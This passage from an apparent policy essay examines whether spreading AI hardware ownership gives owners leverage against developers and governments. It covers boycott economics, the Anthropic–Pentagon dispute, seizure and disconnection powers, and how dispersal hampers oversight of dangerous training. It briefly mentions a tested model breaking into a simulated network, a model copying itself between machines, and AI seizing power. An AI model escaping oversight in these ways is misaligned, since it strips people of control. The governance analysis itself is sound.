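| Can the other side stockpile it? | Only some of its products, such as coal | Yes, both chips and trained models |
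| Can the other side replace it? | Training skilled staff can take years | Similar chips will do, and the total grows quickly |
| Can it run without its owner's consent? | No | Yes, for anyone with access to the machine |
| Can its owners organise? | Often, because they work side by side and share a grievance | With difficulty, though they can sign binding contracts |

Hardware owners can sell their hardware permanently, which is a serious weakness in bargaining. An owner who sells a chip can no longer withhold it, whereas a worker who accepts a bad wage this year can still strike next year, because modern law doesn't let people sell a lifetime of labour.

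The size of an employer's stockpile can determine in advance whether a strike will succeed. In 1981 Margaret Thatcher's government backed down from closing British coal mines, partly because power stations had too little coal to withstand a miners' strike. The government then built up the power stations' stocks, and the miners who struck in 1984 went back to work a year later without an agreement. A developer's finished models are a similar reserve, since they keep running if hardware owners refuse to train the next one.

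Hardware owners can hold out longer than workers. Workers on strike lose the wages they live on, while a town that bought its server outright loses only the rent it could have earned. An owner repaying a loan is in a weaker position, because the payments continue while the machines are idle.

Equipment owners have used this kind of power against a government before. In October 1972, Chile's truck owners, most of whom had one or a few vehicles, took their trucks off the road to protest a plan for a state trucking company in the far south. Much of the country had no other way to move goods, and shops and professional associations joined the protest. The strike ended in early November, after President Salvador Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. A second truckers' strike in 1973 was still going on when the armed forces overthrew him.

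The truckers had several advantages that chip owners would lack. They belonged to a strong national confederation, many drove their own trucks, and the government couldn't import tens of thousands of vehicles and drivers in a few weeks. A US Senate inquiry later found that Chilean groups receiving CIA money had also supported the strikers. The case shows that scattered owners can put heavy pressure on a government, but also that they may use this power against an elected one.

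### How many owners a boycott needs

Suppose 100 owners hold equal amounts of compute, and a developer needs the machines of any 80 of them for a project. If the project goes ahead, it earns a fixed sum after everyone's normal costs, and otherwise it earns nothing.

The Shapley value is one way to work out how much each party contributes. Imagine that the developer and the owners join the project one at a time, in random order, and that whoever makes it possible by joining gets the credit. Each party's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. The developer gets the credit if at least 80 owners have joined before it. It is equally likely to come in any of the 101 places, and 21 of those have at least 80 owners ahead. Its share is therefore 21/101, or about 21%. With n owners, of whom the developer needs k:

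Developer's share = (n − k + 1) / (n + 1)

If the developer needs only 10 of the 100 owners, its share rises to 90%. Each owner's share falls from about 0.8% to 0.1%.

Competition between the owners could leave them with even less. In game theory, the "core" is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by making its own deal. When the developer needs 80 owners out of 100, it can do without any one of them. If an owner insisted on even 1% of the gain, the developer and the other 99 could leave that owner out and share the 1% themselves. This applies to every owner, so the only division in the core gives the developer the whole gain and the owners just cover their costs. The result is the same whenever the developer needs fewer than all the owners (k < n), even if it needs 99 of the 100.

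Owners can escape this competition by refusing together. To stop the project, a boycott needs n − k + 1 members, which is 21 if the developer needs 80 owners and 91 if it needs 10. Members also have to refuse offers to defect. The table assumes that the developer needs 80 owners and would give up half the gain to settle with a boycott that holds. The developer could instead spend up to that half on persuading members to defect.

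| Members of the boycott | Each member's share if it holds | Defectors needed to break it | Most the developer could offer each defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2.4% | 1 | 50% |
| 30 | 1.7% | 10 | 5% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 30 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 80 | 0.6% |

A boycott with the minimum number of members would be very fragile, because the developer could offer one member 21 times what they would get by staying loyal. Adding members weakens the incentive to defect but never eliminates it. Each member could put down a deposit that they would lose by defecting. With 30 members, the deposit would have to exceed about 3.3% of the project's gain.

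In practice, developers are closer to needing 10 of 100 owners than 80. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. If 100 owners had held equal shares of all that compute, OpenAI would have needed 11 of them, and a boycott would have needed 90 to succeed. A dispersal scheme that held 10% of the world's compute could by itself stop only a user that needed more than 90%.

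A hardware shortage can strengthen the owners' bargaining position, much as low unemployment helps workers. Suppose 60 of the 100 owners have already committed their machines to other customers, and the developer needs 35 of the remaining 40. Six owners could then stop the project by refusing to take part. They would have to act quickly, because the shortage would ease as contracts expired and manufacturers delivered new chips.

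Boycotts would also be expensive. If 21 owners each had 1% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, a 30-day boycott would cost them about $8 billion in lost rent at the September 2026 price of an H100. In one respect, the model underestimates small boycotts, because it assumes that a boycott either stops the project or has no effect. Most developers could carry on with less compute, so a boycott too small to stop them might still slow them down.

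### When central ownership produces more

Owners may also decide they would be better off selling. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask which pattern of ownership produces the most total value. In their model, a headquarters works with two local managers, each of whom uses one asset, such as a café. All three put in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood want to eat. They then divide the proceeds according to their Shapley values.

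Ownership matters because negotiations can fail. A manager who owns the café can still earn something from it without headquarters, so the manager has more reason to put in effort. But if headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which makes everyone's effort more productive.

The result depends on two numbers. The first, a, is the share of the extra output from a manager's effort that the manager could realise alone, compared with working alongside headquarters. The second, λ, is the factor by which directing both assets together raises that output. Leaving out a part that is the same either way, a manager's incentive is λ/6 if headquarters owns the assets and 1/6 + a/2 if the managers own them. The a/2 is there because a manager joins before headquarters in half of all possible orders and is then credited with what the café can earn alone. Central ownership therefore gives managers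 the stronger incentive if:

λ > 1 + 3a

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the assets, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive. Central ownership can also be more productive when the condition doesn't hold.

With N local owners instead of two, and a headquarters able to manage all their assets, the 3 becomes (N + 1)/(N − 1). That makes central ownership easier to justify:

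| Share realised alone (a) | Gain needed with 2 owners (λ) | Gain needed with 100 owners (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| 0.25 | Above 1.75 | Above 1.26 |
| 0.5 | Above 2.5 | Above 1.51 |
| 1 | Above 4 | Above 2.02 |

If headquarters could manage only half of the assets, the figures for 100 owners would double. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to remove this limit by letting one organisation process far more information, and to record local knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads. In the model, local ownership has an advantage only until headquarters can copy what the café's manager knows about the neighbourhood's tastes.

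For training on a town's server, *a* is close to zero, so even a small gain from joint direction favours a single owner. A town can do most of its inference alone, so *a* is closer to 1, and a single owner is favoured only if a large operator can roughly double the chips' output. DeepSeek charges slightly less than half of what a request costs on ten busy, shared town servers, which puts inference near the dividing line. This comparison is loose because the model deals with incentives to put in effort, not running costs.

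A weak outside option also creates pressure to sell. Suppose a large operator could earn $150,000 a year from a town's server, while the town could earn only $40,000 running it alone. Selling would create a gain of $110,000 a year, and splitting that gain evenly would give the town the equivalent of $95,000 a year, more than twice what it could earn alone. If the town could earn $120,000 alone, an even split would give it $135,000, only 12.5% more. The owners with the worst alternatives therefore gain the most from selling, even though they get the lowest price.

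As with individual compute entitlements, neither the buyer nor the seller has to consider how a sale weakens the wider check on power. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that concentrated companies can gain influence through lobbying and through control over what people read. They also point out that merger rules and laws separating businesses can keep ownership spread out even where central ownership would be more efficient. A society might reasonably accept the resulting loss of output, but it would have to do so by law.

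### Will capital owners go the way of the aristocracy?

Some writers doubt that owning capital of any kind would preserve people's power. Before the Industrial Revolution, Europe's landed aristocracy owned most of the important capital and dominated politics, yet it lost its leading position within about two centuries. Others expect capital to matter more than ever. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, predict that full automation will bring ever-increasing inequality that favours today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors.

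The aristocrats' land became less important as factories, railways and mines produced more of the economic growth. Chips could become less important too, if robots or energy became the scarcest resource. Owners could protect themselves by investing in a bit of everything. Scott Alexander describes a version of this argument in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*: if AI gives everyone equally good investment advice, all capital grows at the same rate, and each person keeps about the same share of wealth. But outsiders often can't buy into the most promising new companies early on. Diversifying would also turn hardware owners into ordinary shareholders, who receive income but have no machines to withhold.

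Landowners also failed to capture the value that newcomers created. They knew what a field could produce and set a farmer's rent accordingly, but they couldn't tell how much a factory would earn. Suppose the original owners start with an entire economy, which then doubles in size ten times. If they get 99% of the growth they need to keep their share constant during each doubling, they end up with 95% of the economy. If they get only half of that growth, they end up with less than 6%.

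People who expect capital to matter more reply that industrialists could rise because they had rare skills. If anyone with money could buy an AI system that did an entrepreneur's work, newcomers without money would have little chance of displacing the rich. This seems right as long as people own the AI systems. But if AI systems could own property and reinvest their earnings, they could displace human owners much as the industrialists displaced the aristocracy.

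Even if capital keeps its value, dilution would shrink the share of any household that lives on the rent from its chips. Trammell and Patel's patient investors are therefore more likely to be large companies and very rich families than small owners.

Owners also don't necessarily control how their business is run. Managers usually know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers working at high speed could be even harder to supervise. An AI system that reliably followed its owner's instructions would solve this problem, but methods for making AI systems reliable are still imperfect, and most hardware owners would be running models that someone else had trained.

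The British aristocracy lost its veto over government, but some aristocrats stayed rich. In 1911, Parliament took away the House of Lords' power to block budgets and left it able only to delay most other laws. The Lords agreed under the threat that the king would create hundreds of new peers to outvote them. Yet the Grosvenor family, headed by the Duke of Westminster, still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London and remains one of the richest in Britain. Hardware owners could likewise stay comfortable for generations after losing their political leverage.

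Alexander has his own doubts about a permanent ruling class of capital owners. He thinks it fairly likely that governments would tax great fortunes heavily, and allows that property might stop meaning much. He also suggests that if many companies and smaller institutions had their own AI systems, no group might be strong enough to overthrow the government. This separate argument for dispersal depends on rivals keeping one another in check and doesn't require anyone to organise a boycott.

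Predictions on both sides depend heavily on what happens to property rights. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. The aristocrats mostly lost power under governments that still recognised their titles to land, so secure property would not by itself give hardware owners leverage.

### What would bring owners closest to a union's strength

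Owners would have the most bargaining power if they controlled machines that a particular government or company could not quickly do without. Suppose a government runs its tax, payroll and benefit systems on machines belonging to ten independent public operators, and needs nine of them to keep up with the work. Any two could cause serious disruption by withholding their machines, even if all ten together held a tiny fraction of the world's compute. It could take the government months to move confidential records and tested software elsewhere. The operators would be in a similar position to the workers at Flint, as long as the government had no complete backup.

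A group like this would also need a reserve fund, a ban on selling the machines, and deposits that members lose if they break an agreed boycott. Schmalz and colleagues use the term "institutional power" for legal rights that still help workers when their other sources of power weaken. The nearest equivalent for hardware owners would be a legal right to refuse certain work, with courts that punish governments for retaliating. Without such protection, the operators would depend on the government's restraint, as the strikers at Flint did.

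Members need reasons to stay in an association in uneventful years. *Precarious Associational Power* describes how German employers' associations responded to members' changing needs by offering them exclusive services. An association of hardware owners could offer spare parts, repairs and shared engineers, which many small owners need anyway.

Developers might accept a strong association of hardware owners more readily than a moderately strong one. Wright argues that employers do worse as workers become better organised, but that beyond a certain point further organisation helps employers, though they never do as well as they would with a weak workforce. Strong unions can hold down wage demands during labour shortages and get members to keep agreements. Similarly, a large owners' association could promise a developer steady capacity at a stable price and stop its own members from breaking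 the deal. Wright acknowledges that direct evidence for the pattern among employers and workers is hard to find.

The Chilean case is a reason to limit what such a group could do. The law could exempt hospitals and emergency services from any stoppage, and allow one only in defined circumstances, such as a government cancelling an election or defying the highest court. It could also require seven of the ten operators to vote for a stoppage. A small faction would then struggle to extract concessions by threatening one, but a government that wanted to stay in power illegally could block a stoppage by winning over only four operators.

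## Holding out against seizure, orders and disconnection

Owners who refuse work from a government have to expect the government to respond. It can withhold contracts, issue binding orders, buy or seize the machines, cut off their electricity or send armed officers. Spreading hardware among more owners helps against some of these measures much more than against others.

### A supplier that refused the Pentagon's terms

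The best-documented recent case involves a model developer, Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. If it refused, he would exclude it as a "supply chain risk", or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

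Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury removed it within a week. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

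Rivals made Anthropic's refusal less of a problem for the Pentagon. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the last of its peers not supplying a new internal military network. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon. Even so, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The Pentagon also gave itself six months to replace Claude, which suggests that it couldn't quickly do without the model.

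The courts have disagreed. A federal judge in California suspended the measures on 26 March, 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them, and ruled in August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. But the Pentagon had also relied on a 2018 law, which Anthropic had to challenge in Washington. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals court there refused to suspend the exclusion in April and upheld it in September.

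A federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's labeling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Claude's restrictions had more than once blocked tasks government users requested. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree.

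Thayer (2026) defends the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a company may decline the Pentagon's business, but that a critical supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which the California judge agreed it could do, but not to make contractors end unrelated business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later said that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

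A government could put similar pressure on owners without touching the hardware, by attaching conditions to a town's grants or a cooperative's licences and contracts. If there were a thousand owners, it would have to punish each of them, or punish a few and hope to frighten the rest. One owner's victory in court might not protect the others, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that federal judges can generally block a policy only for the people who sue. Owners should therefore agree in advance to sue together.

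The California judge also found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down models already running on the Pentagon's systems. A town with a downloaded model has the same protection, so a government couldn't stop the town's service by pressuring the developer.

### Priority orders and forced contracts

Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the Act, which dates from the Korean War, gives the president two main powers over suppliers. A priority order moves the government's job to the front of the queue, so a town's own requests would wait while its server did federal work. The government routinely issues these orders. The president can also make a company accept a contract, or allocate materials, services and facilities. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and its limits are unclear.

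By default, a supplier may reject an order for a service it doesn't provide. A town that has never rented out its server therefore has a better case for refusing than a cooperative that sells spare capacity. Wilfully disobeying a valid order can bring a year in prison, so Rozenshtein expects a company in Anthropic's position to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order.

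Having many owners adds little work for officials if one rule can cover them all. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act to restrict mask and glove exports through a single rule for every exporter. A priority order to a chip supplier could also delay a town's spare parts without mentioning the town.

Towns have one argument that companies lack, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that the federal government can't make local officials carry out a federal programme. The Act's definitions cover state and local governments, so a court would have to decide whether that ruling protects a town's server.

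The requirement that orders serve national defence may not restrain a president much. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that administrations of both parties have kept widening the definition of national defence. CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) that the Trump administration turned to the Act's funding in October 2026 to increase fuel production. But the Act is temporary, and Congress can narrow it at each renewal.

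A government could also use antitrust law against a boycott. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers in Washington had illegally fixed prices by jointly refusing to represent poor defendants until the city paid more. Unions have an exemption from antitrust law, but hardware owners don't. A boycott over a cancelled election might be protected as political expression, as a civil-rights boycott of shops was in a 1982 ruling by the court, but that case involved customers rather than competing sellers.

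Meanwhile, the government can help its own suppliers cooperate. *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) quotes an official who wanted to use the Act to let companies "essentially collude" on supply problems.

### Compulsory purchase and emergency powers

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but the price would not deter it. A thousand town servers cost $300 million, which the federal government spends in less than half an hour. Under a 1931 law, it can take land, including a town's, as soon as it files a declaration and deposits its estimate of the price, and argue about the amount later. Chips are movable property, so officials would need a different law to take them. The Defense Production Act once included a power to requisition equipment, but Congress let that power expire in 1953.

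A president might claim emergency powers instead. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Having many owners didn't slow the seizure, because one executive order covered dozens of companies and officials told the companies' own presidents to keep the mills running. A judge ruled against Truman after three weeks and the Supreme Court did so after eight. The seizure ended because Truman obeyed the Court and gave the mills back.

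Canada's Emergencies Act gives the government broad powers for a limited time. In February 2022 the government used it against truck owners and other protesters who had blocked central Ottawa for more than two weeks. Banks froze over 200 accounts without court orders. Many towing companies had refused to help remove the trucks, but officials could now compel them to do it. Police cleared the streets within a week.

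The emergency would have expired after 30 days, but the government ended it after nine. A federal court ruled that the government had acted unreasonably, but not until 2024, far too late to affect the protest. Although the protesters owned their trucks separately, they relied on the same few banks.

### Cutting power, networks and software

Small sites can survive a power cut much more easily than large ones. The town's server uses 19 kilowatts with cooling. A diesel generator burning 0.3 litres per kilowatt-hour would need about 4,100 litres to run it day and night for 30 days, or about 1,000 litres to run it only during office hours. A one-gigawatt campus would need about 200 road tankers of diesel every day. Large sites may have their own gas turbines, but a government could close the pipeline that supplies them.

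Grid rules can also be less strict for small sites. A 2025 Texas law requires new sites that use at least 75 megawatts to have equipment for cutting their power in a grid emergency, and the thousand town servers use only 19 megawatts in total. But separate ownership would not protect the servers from an official who could order the regional grid to shut down.

A US president who proclaims a state or threat of war can close or take over communications networks. In January 2011, Egypt's government made the main internet providers disconnect almost the whole country for five days. Staff could keep using a server in the town hall during such a shutdown if cables connected it to their offices and they could log in without an outside service. Towns that shared servers over the internet would lose access to them.

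Sharing a software supplier could undo the advantage of having separate sites. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A government that forced a supplier to send a disabling update could stop a thousand servers just as quickly. American courts might resist such an order. Rozenshtein notes that a judge refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone in 2016, although the Defense Production Act would give the government a stronger legal basis than it had then. Owners can protect themselves by testing updates on one machine and installing them manually on the rest.

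### What host communities can stop

A developer needs zoning approval, permits and a grid connection before building a data centre, which gives the host community a chance to stop it. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* argues that people worried about AI oppose data centres because they have this chance, whereas technology companies largely control how AI itself is introduced. Seven in ten Americans oppose a data centre in their area, compared with 53% who oppose a nuclear plant, according to the Gallup poll in The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI’s advance?*. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that by June 2026 more than 800 groups in 49 states were fighting some 1,500 planned data centres.

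Opponents have stopped projects in Chandler, Arizona, and Leesburg, Indiana, among other places, according to The American Prospect's *Demands for Data Center Moratoriums Surge* (2025). A developer told Fortune (2026) that having power for a site can be "futile" without zoning and community support. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that $98 billion of planned development was derailed in a single quarter. If that sum included the chips, it would have paid for about 2 million H100-equivalents at the New Carlisle campus's cost per unit, a tenth of the compute sold by the end of 2025. But companies can build some of these projects later or elsewhere, so the lasting effect is probably much smaller.

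Once a site is running, its hosts can do far less. American law generally protects a building that was legal when its owner built it, even if the zoning changes. The town can enforce noise, water and safety rules, but those rules don't let it choose which models run. About 2,000 American communities own their electricity supplier and could physically disconnect a site. But utilities usually have a duty to serve their customers, so a court would probably order the town to restore the power and might make it pay damages.

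A community that wants lasting influence should therefore negotiate before it grants permission. By the earlier estimate, each day of delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt site about $1.5 million. Buying ten servers for the town would cost the company about as much as two days of delay. The town could own the servers outright and run them in its own buildings without the company's cooperation.

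A moratorium on new data centres is a cruder measure. Senator Sanders called for a national one in December 2025. It would slow the companies' growth, but it would also protect those that already have large sites, and it could block public data centres unless it exempted them. A local moratorium may just move construction to the next county. The federal government can also avoid local zoning by building on its own land, and in 2025 the Department of Energy chose four federal sites for AI data centres.

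### Force and physical attack

A government willing to use force could seize a thousand town servers quickly. If each seizure took four federal agents one day, 4,000 agents could seize them all in a day, and that is less than a third of the agents the FBI employs. Seizing one large campus would take far fewer people. Dispersal therefore means that more officers have to go along with a seizure and more residents see it happen. This could matter if the officers doubted that their orders were legal. Otherwise, dispersal would delay the government by a day or two.

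Wars have damaged data centres. Early in Russia's 2022 invasion, a missile hit a Ukrainian government data centre. Ukraine had recently changed its law to let public bodies store data abroad, and it kept services running from cloud companies' sites elsewhere in Europe, according to Microsoft. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon said that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. Amazon designs each cloud region to keep working if it loses one of its groups of data centres, but the strikes in the Emirates impaired two of that region's three groups.

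These attacks are a good reason to have many sites far apart, but not necessarily many owners. A hyperscaler with data centres on several continents gets the same protection. If an attacker could destroy 20 sites, a thousand towns with one site each would lose 2% of their servers, while a group with 20 larger sites would lose all of theirs.

Each small site is also easier to attack, because few town halls have guards or blast-resistant walls. An attacker might be able to shut down the servers without entering the building, by cutting off their power. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, left about 45,000 customers without power, some of them for four days.

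### Thirty days against an order

Thirty days is a useful target because owners might wait roughly that long for a first court ruling. The steel companies got one in three weeks and Anthropic in just under four. Owners should also prepare to lose, since the Washington court refused Anthropic's emergency request 30 days after the company filed its case. The checklist assumes a town with one eight-chip server.

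| Need | What to have ready |
|---|---|
| A legal decision | A written rule on who may refuse an order or comply under protest, and a lawyer with a draft request for emergency relief |
| Allies | An agreement with owners in several states to sue together |
| Electricity | A generator and 4,100 litres of diesel, or 1,000 litres for office hours only |
| Network | Cables from the server to the offices, and logins that work without the internet |
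| Software | Local copies of the model, drivers and essential documents, with no licence that needs outside approval |
| Hardware | A second server in another building, with its own generator and fuel |
| Staff | Two people who can each restart the service alone |
| Money | A month's wages and bills, held in at least two banks |

Permanent chip failures are a small risk over 30 days. If 5% of chips fail each year, there is about a 3% chance that at least one of the server's eight chips will fail in that time. The second server mainly protects against fire, theft and seizure.

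The legal decision may be the hardest part to prepare. A town council can vote to refuse an order, but the engineer who carries out its decision could be the one prosecuted. The town should promise in advance to pay for the engineer's defence, and let anyone unwilling to take that risk step aside.

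## Tracking dangerous training when hardware is widely owned

A town that can resist an abusive order because it has a generator, local software and a second server could also resist a reasonable one, such as an order to stop training or running a dangerous AI model. Many proposals for preventing AI catastrophes assume that governments can find and stop the chips doing this work. Spreading ownership makes that harder, though how much harder depends on whether the danger comes from training a new model or running an existing one.

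### Why overseers watch large sites

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) argue for overseeing AI through its hardware because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and comes from a concentrated industry. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, so it is hard to hide, and inspectors who count its chips can work out how large a model it could train. But finding a data centre doesn't reveal what it is running.

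Some governments have already based rules on how much compute a model takes to train. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that both relied on developers' own figures, with no independent way to check them.

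A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. Kimi K2.5, for example, falls below the EU's threshold even though it roughly matches Grok 4, which took far more compute to train. Compute thresholds are therefore better at catching the first model with a new ability than at catching the models that later match it.

### Inspecting one site or a hundred owners

A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of peak speed. They could all be at one site, or a hundred owners could have 290 each. In the table, each inspection visit is assumed to take six person-days of travel, interviews and paperwork, plus one person-day for every 1,000 chips counted.

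| | One site with 29,000 chips | 100 sites with 290 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 1 | 100 |
| Power per site, before cooling | 37 megawatts | 370 kilowatts |
| Work to visit every site once | 35 person-days | 629 person-days |
| Full-time inspectors for four rounds a year | Fewer than 1 | About 11 |

Inspecting the hundred owners takes 18 times as much work, but a small office could still do it. A large dispersal scheme would take much more. If a tenth of the compute sold by the end of 2025 were held by owners with 290 chips each, there would be about 6,900 owners, and visiting each one four times a year would take nearly 800 inspectors. The inspections would take about twelve times as many days as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors spend at nuclear sites.

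Inspectors wouldn't have to visit every owner, however. Suppose 100 of the 6,900 owners were secretly training a model together. If inspectors visited a random 5% of owners during the run, they would have a 99.4% chance of reaching at least one participant. But if they recognised what was happening on only one in ten visits to participants, their chance of discovering the run would fall to 39%. Any of the 100 owners might also report it.

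Software could help decide where to look. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Those tests involved cooperative cloud providers, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against people trying to evade detection. A program that wrongly flagged 5% of honest owners would also produce about 345 false alarms in each round.

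Spreading a training run across many owners also slows it. By the earlier rule for training across many sites, a hundred owners would need about 2.4 times as much compute as a single site. Their run would take about 240 days, which would give inspectors more time to find it.

### What decentralised training does to oversight

Kryś and colleagues expect low-communication training, in which distant sites exchange updates only occasionally, to make large training runs harder to detect. Rules based on a run's total compute would also be harder to enforce, because each cloud provider might see only part of the run. The researchers say that checks on customers' identities and data-centre workloads aren't improving fast enough to keep up.

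Shutting down a run could be harder still. If participants coordinated directly with one another, a government might have no operator to shut down, and the network could replace machines that dropped out. Kryś and colleagues note that people who build decentralised AI recognise this problem but have no clear solution. No training network was fully decentralised when they wrote in 2025, and companies organised the two largest open runs of 2026, so a regulator could have contacted those companies.

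In their view, export controls remain useful because a leading model still needs just as many chips. They suggest the controls could also cover memory speed and the networking equipment inside servers.

Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in decentralised training. Owners of private data, such as recordings from cars, could help train a model without sharing the data. Countries could train models together while keeping their data at home, and cheap, collectively owned models might help prevent a few companies or states from gaining too much power. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall. They propose judging it by the risk it adds to what already exists, and think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay far behind the leading ones and defences improve. By that standard, decentralised training runs have added little risk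 so far, because they have been tiny compared with leading runs.

### Running a capable model takes little hardware

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test of whether AI models could break into a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network as having strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

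Real attacks could be harder, because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. The cost is still low. At $168 over 15.4 hours, it comes to about $11 an hour, which would have rented three or four H100s in September 2026. A model like this probably needs more chips than that to hold its weights, but those chips can work on many jobs at once. By comparison, the final training run for a model like Grok 4 costs about $700 million.

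Spreading hardware ownership therefore adds little to this danger, because an attacker who needs so few chips can already rent them. Access to the model matters much more. OpenAI can monitor the people who use GPT-6.2 Astra, ban them or withdraw the model. Nobody has this control over an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that users can remove its safeguards.

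AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading models in cyber skills, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If that lag continued, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

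Dispersal could still increase the danger indirectly. A thousand towns that depended on open-weight models would have a strong reason to oppose any law restricting the release of such models, even if the next one was unusually dangerous. Some harmful uses, such as running millions of agents to flood a country with propaganda, need far more than a few chips. Monitoring large sites would help detect these uses, but *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that many small deployments could together rival a large one without any attracting attention.

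### Pauses, recalls and who orders them

If a government orders the hundred owners to stop and 90 obey, the other ten can continue a joint training run, but it will take them at least ten times as long. A pause in training can therefore work even if some owners ignore it. But if the danger comes from running a finished model, the ten still have 2,900 chips, hundreds of times the number needed for one break-in, so recalling a dangerous model may require almost everyone to comply.

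Concentrated ownership makes it easier to track dangerous training and to shut hardware down. At the end of 2025, orders to five hyperscalers would have reached 71% of the world's AI compute. If a scheme put a tenth of that compute in town servers, there would be about 100,000 servers. Even if 99% of the towns switched theirs off within a day, a thousand would still be running. That could be a serious problem in an emergency, such as a model copying itself from machine to machine.

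Sastry and colleagues describe several ways to centralise control further. Governments could buy most of the leading chips and decide when to release them, or develop advanced AI in one international project. Such a project might be easier to secure than many separate ones, and could halt if a member raised concerns. But the power to stop dangerous training runs can also be used to stop an opposition party's machines. Sastry and colleagues warn that a government chip reserve might give its officials excessive power, and that a single AI project could fall under the control of an oppressive government.

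Central control also doesn't guarantee a pause in dangerous training. A government that believes it is racing a rival may shut down everyone else's sites while keeping its own running. If the most dangerous training run belongs to whoever can order a shutdown, concentrating the hardware has made the problem worse.

Much of this conflict disappears for small owners. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale compute from oversight, partly to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power. Leading training runs need tens of thousands of chips, so regulators could supervise very large sites closely and leave town servers alone. The conflict is much sharper for regional clusters and hardware pooled for joint training runs, which are large enough to train powerful models and also the most likely to give owners leverage.

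### Making society harder to harm

Drago and Laine would rather strengthen society's defences than have governments lock AI down to prevent a catastrophe. Their suggested defences against biological threats include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new diseases and killing airborne germs with ultraviolet light. To defend against cyberattacks, they want AI to rewrite old, vulnerable software and help prove that important programs are secure. They propose that governments fund this work on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines.

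They also think an AI system would have more difficulty seizing power if many people had capable AI, unless the system could improve itself extremely quickly.

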